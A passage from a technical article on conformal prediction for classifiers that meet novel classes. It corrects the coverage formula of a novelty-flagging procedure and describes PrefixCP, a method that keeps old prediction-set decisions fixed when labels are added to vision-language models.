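Equal weights did worse than the ordinary class probability, which suggests that the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, although F1 also does not count all errors equally. Almost all of the improvement came from tuning. Without the fourth term, the tuned scores were within 0.01 of those in the table. Tuning requires validation examples of both strangers and enrolled people, and the best weights vary between datasets. On questions from Yahoo Answers, where nearly all errors were false rejections, HolUE did better, scoring 0.77 against 0.66 at the 10% setting.

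### A pipeline with a second novelty threshold

Ngnie's CP-POL is a single procedure that chooses between known labels, a novelty flag and a forced label. Let p_y be the classifier's probability for label y, and let s(x) be one minus the highest of these probabilities.

1. Keep every known label with 1 − p_y ≤ q, where q is the conformal cutoff.
2. If any label remains, return the set.
3. If none remains and s(x) > t, return "NOVEL".
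4. Otherwise, return the single most likely label.

Ngnie's coverage formula counts a "NOVEL" output as correct for a novel input:

overall coverage ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) + π · P(s > t | novel).

This formula is guaranteed only when t is at least q, although the theorem is stated for every threshold t. The known set is empty exactly when s(x) > q, so an input is flagged only when its score exceeds both q and t. The last probability should therefore be P(s > max(q, t) | novel).

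Suppose α = 0.1, π = 0.1, q = 0.6 and t = 0.3, and 80% of novel inputs score above 0.3 but only 30% score above 0.6. The printed formula gives a coverage guarantee of 89%, while the corrected one gives 84%. The five-point difference comes from novel inputs that score between the two thresholds and receive known labels.

Ngnie chooses t to meet a target false alarm rate and doesn't compare it with q. But t can easily fall below q, because q depends on the probability of the true label, while s depends on the highest probability. When the classifier is wrong, the true label's probability may be tiny even though the highest probability is large.

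His CIFAR-100 results also don't match the procedure as written. Steps 3 and 4 apply only to empty sets, so they cannot reduce coverage of known classes. But coverage was about 86%, compared with 89% for a standard conformal method in the same test. He may have flagged every image with s(x) > t, whether or not its label set was empty. False alarms would then reduce coverage of known classes, and detection would depend on t alone, as it appears to in the reported rates.

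Testing for novelty first is reasonable if the user counts false novelty flags toward the allowed error rate. For 90% coverage of known classes, a user could allow 5% for false novelty flags and 5% for label sets that omit the true class. Alternatively, the user can keep Ngnie's order and set t no lower than q.

Step 4 has a separate problem when t is above q. With q = 0.6 and t = 0.8, an input whose top class has a probability of 0.30 fails the test for every label but still receives one, while an input with two classes at 0.45 receives both. The first input gets the more specific answer even though its top class is less probable, and the user can't tell that answer from an ordinary one-label set. Marking forced labels would let the user distinguish them.

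### Turning rejected inputs into a new class

Once someone names a group of rejected inputs, their class has labelled examples and becomes known. At α = 0.1, it needs the usual minimum of nine calibration examples, plus others for training. In the earlier example, 1% of inputs are novel and a person checks about nine rejected inputs to find each novel one. Finding nine examples of a class would then take about 80 checks if all the novel inputs belong to that class, and more if they don't.

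The rejected members of a new class are not a random sample of it. In the example with N(0,1) and N(2,1), they are the 64% of the class above 1.645. If a user calibrates the new class on these examples alone, its region may start at 1.645 and keep 95% of the members above that point. Coverage of the whole class would then be only 61%. The user can avoid this by also labeling a random sample of the accepted inputs, which will contain some of the members the detector missed.

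The inputs most likely to be novel are not always the most useful ones to label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal score for detecting novel inputs is the density ratio e(x)/f(x), while the ideal score for choosing what to label is an estimate of how much each new label would reduce the retrained model's errors. For example, a single corrupted image may look extremely novel, but labeling it may not improve the model. In a comparison of fourteen methods on data with repeated human labels, some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another.

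### Old decisions change when a class is added

Adding a class can change decisions about the existing ones, even if the classifier needs no retraining. In *Coverage Hides Churn*, Sharma and Tapadiya (2026) study vision-language models, where a user adds a class by supplying its name and a few labelled images for calibration. They give the example of a product catalogue that sends an image for review whenever its prediction set includes "damaged packaging". After new product categories are added, that label may drop out of the set, so the image isn't reviewed even though neither the image nor its similarity to the label has changed.

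The cause is a normaliser that all the labels share. Let a_j be the similarity between an image and label j, K the number of labels on the list, and T the model's temperature. The score of label c, where higher means a better fit, is

a_c − T log[(1/K) Σ_j exp(a_j/T)].

The subtracted term is a kind of average over the whole list, so adding a label that matches the image well lowers the score of every old one. For example, suppose T = 0.01 and the list has two labels, with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20. The label at 0.30 scores 0.007. If the user adds labels with similarities of 0.32 and 0.10, its score falls to −0.007, and a cutoff of zero would remove it from the set.

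New labels that don't match the image have the opposite effect, but doubling the label list can raise an old label's score by at most T log 2. A new label that closely matches the image can lower an old label's score by much more. Old labels therefore leave prediction sets far more often than they enter them.

Recalibration restores the coverage guarantee but changes many decisions about the old labels. Sharma and Tapadiya tested two models on five image collections, in eleven settings with a 90% coverage target. They calibrated half of the classes, added the other half, and recalibrated every class using the full list. At least one decision about an old label changed on 53% to 90% of new images. Between 12% and 53% of the old labels that had been in the prediction sets dropped out.

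Many of the labels that dropped out were wrong, so these figures do not mean that most images got worse predictions. A low rate of change per label can affect most images because each image has dozens or hundreds of old labels. Coverage doesn't measure these changes because it concerns only the true label. In five settings where Sharma and Tapadiya updated the scores but kept the old cutoffs, coverage of the old classes moved by at most one percentage point, while 60% to 67% of images had a changed decision.

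The proposed fix, PrefixCP, scores each class against the label list that existed when the user added that class. If a gallery starts with Ana and Ben and later adds Chen, the scores for Ana and Ben still use the two-name list, while Chen's score uses all three names. The scores no longer form a single set of probabilities, but per-class calibration doesn't require them to. Class-conditional coverage still holds, and later additions never change an old decision.

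The price is larger prediction sets, as the results on Food-101, a collection of food photographs, show:

| Labels used in the normaliser | Labels per set | Old decisions stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None (similarity alone) | 17.74 | Yes |
| The original list, for every class | 13.73 | Yes |
| The list when each class was added (PrefixCP) | 12.15 | Yes |
| The full current list, with recalibration | 11.03 | No |

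The sets are large partly because Sharma and Tapadiya blurred the photographs heavily to make the task harder. Across all settings, PrefixCP closed 41% to 59% of the gap between using the original list and recalibrating with the full one. The order in which classes are added also matters. When Sharma and Tapadiya added the Food-101 classes one at a time, in the worst order they tried, the average set grew from 12.15 to 13.00 labels. Adding classes in larger groups generally gave smaller sets.

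PrefixCP also makes rejected inputs easier to handle because it keeps old decisions fixed. An input with an empty set can gain only newly added labels, so a user can recheck stored rejections against the new classes alone. But it also keeps old mistakes, and its guarantee no longer holds if the user deletes a class, rewords its description or updates the model. Sharma and Tapadiya recommend recalibrating when small sets matter most and changes to old decisions are acceptable. PrefixCP suits systems like the catalogue, where a particular label triggers an action that has to keep working.
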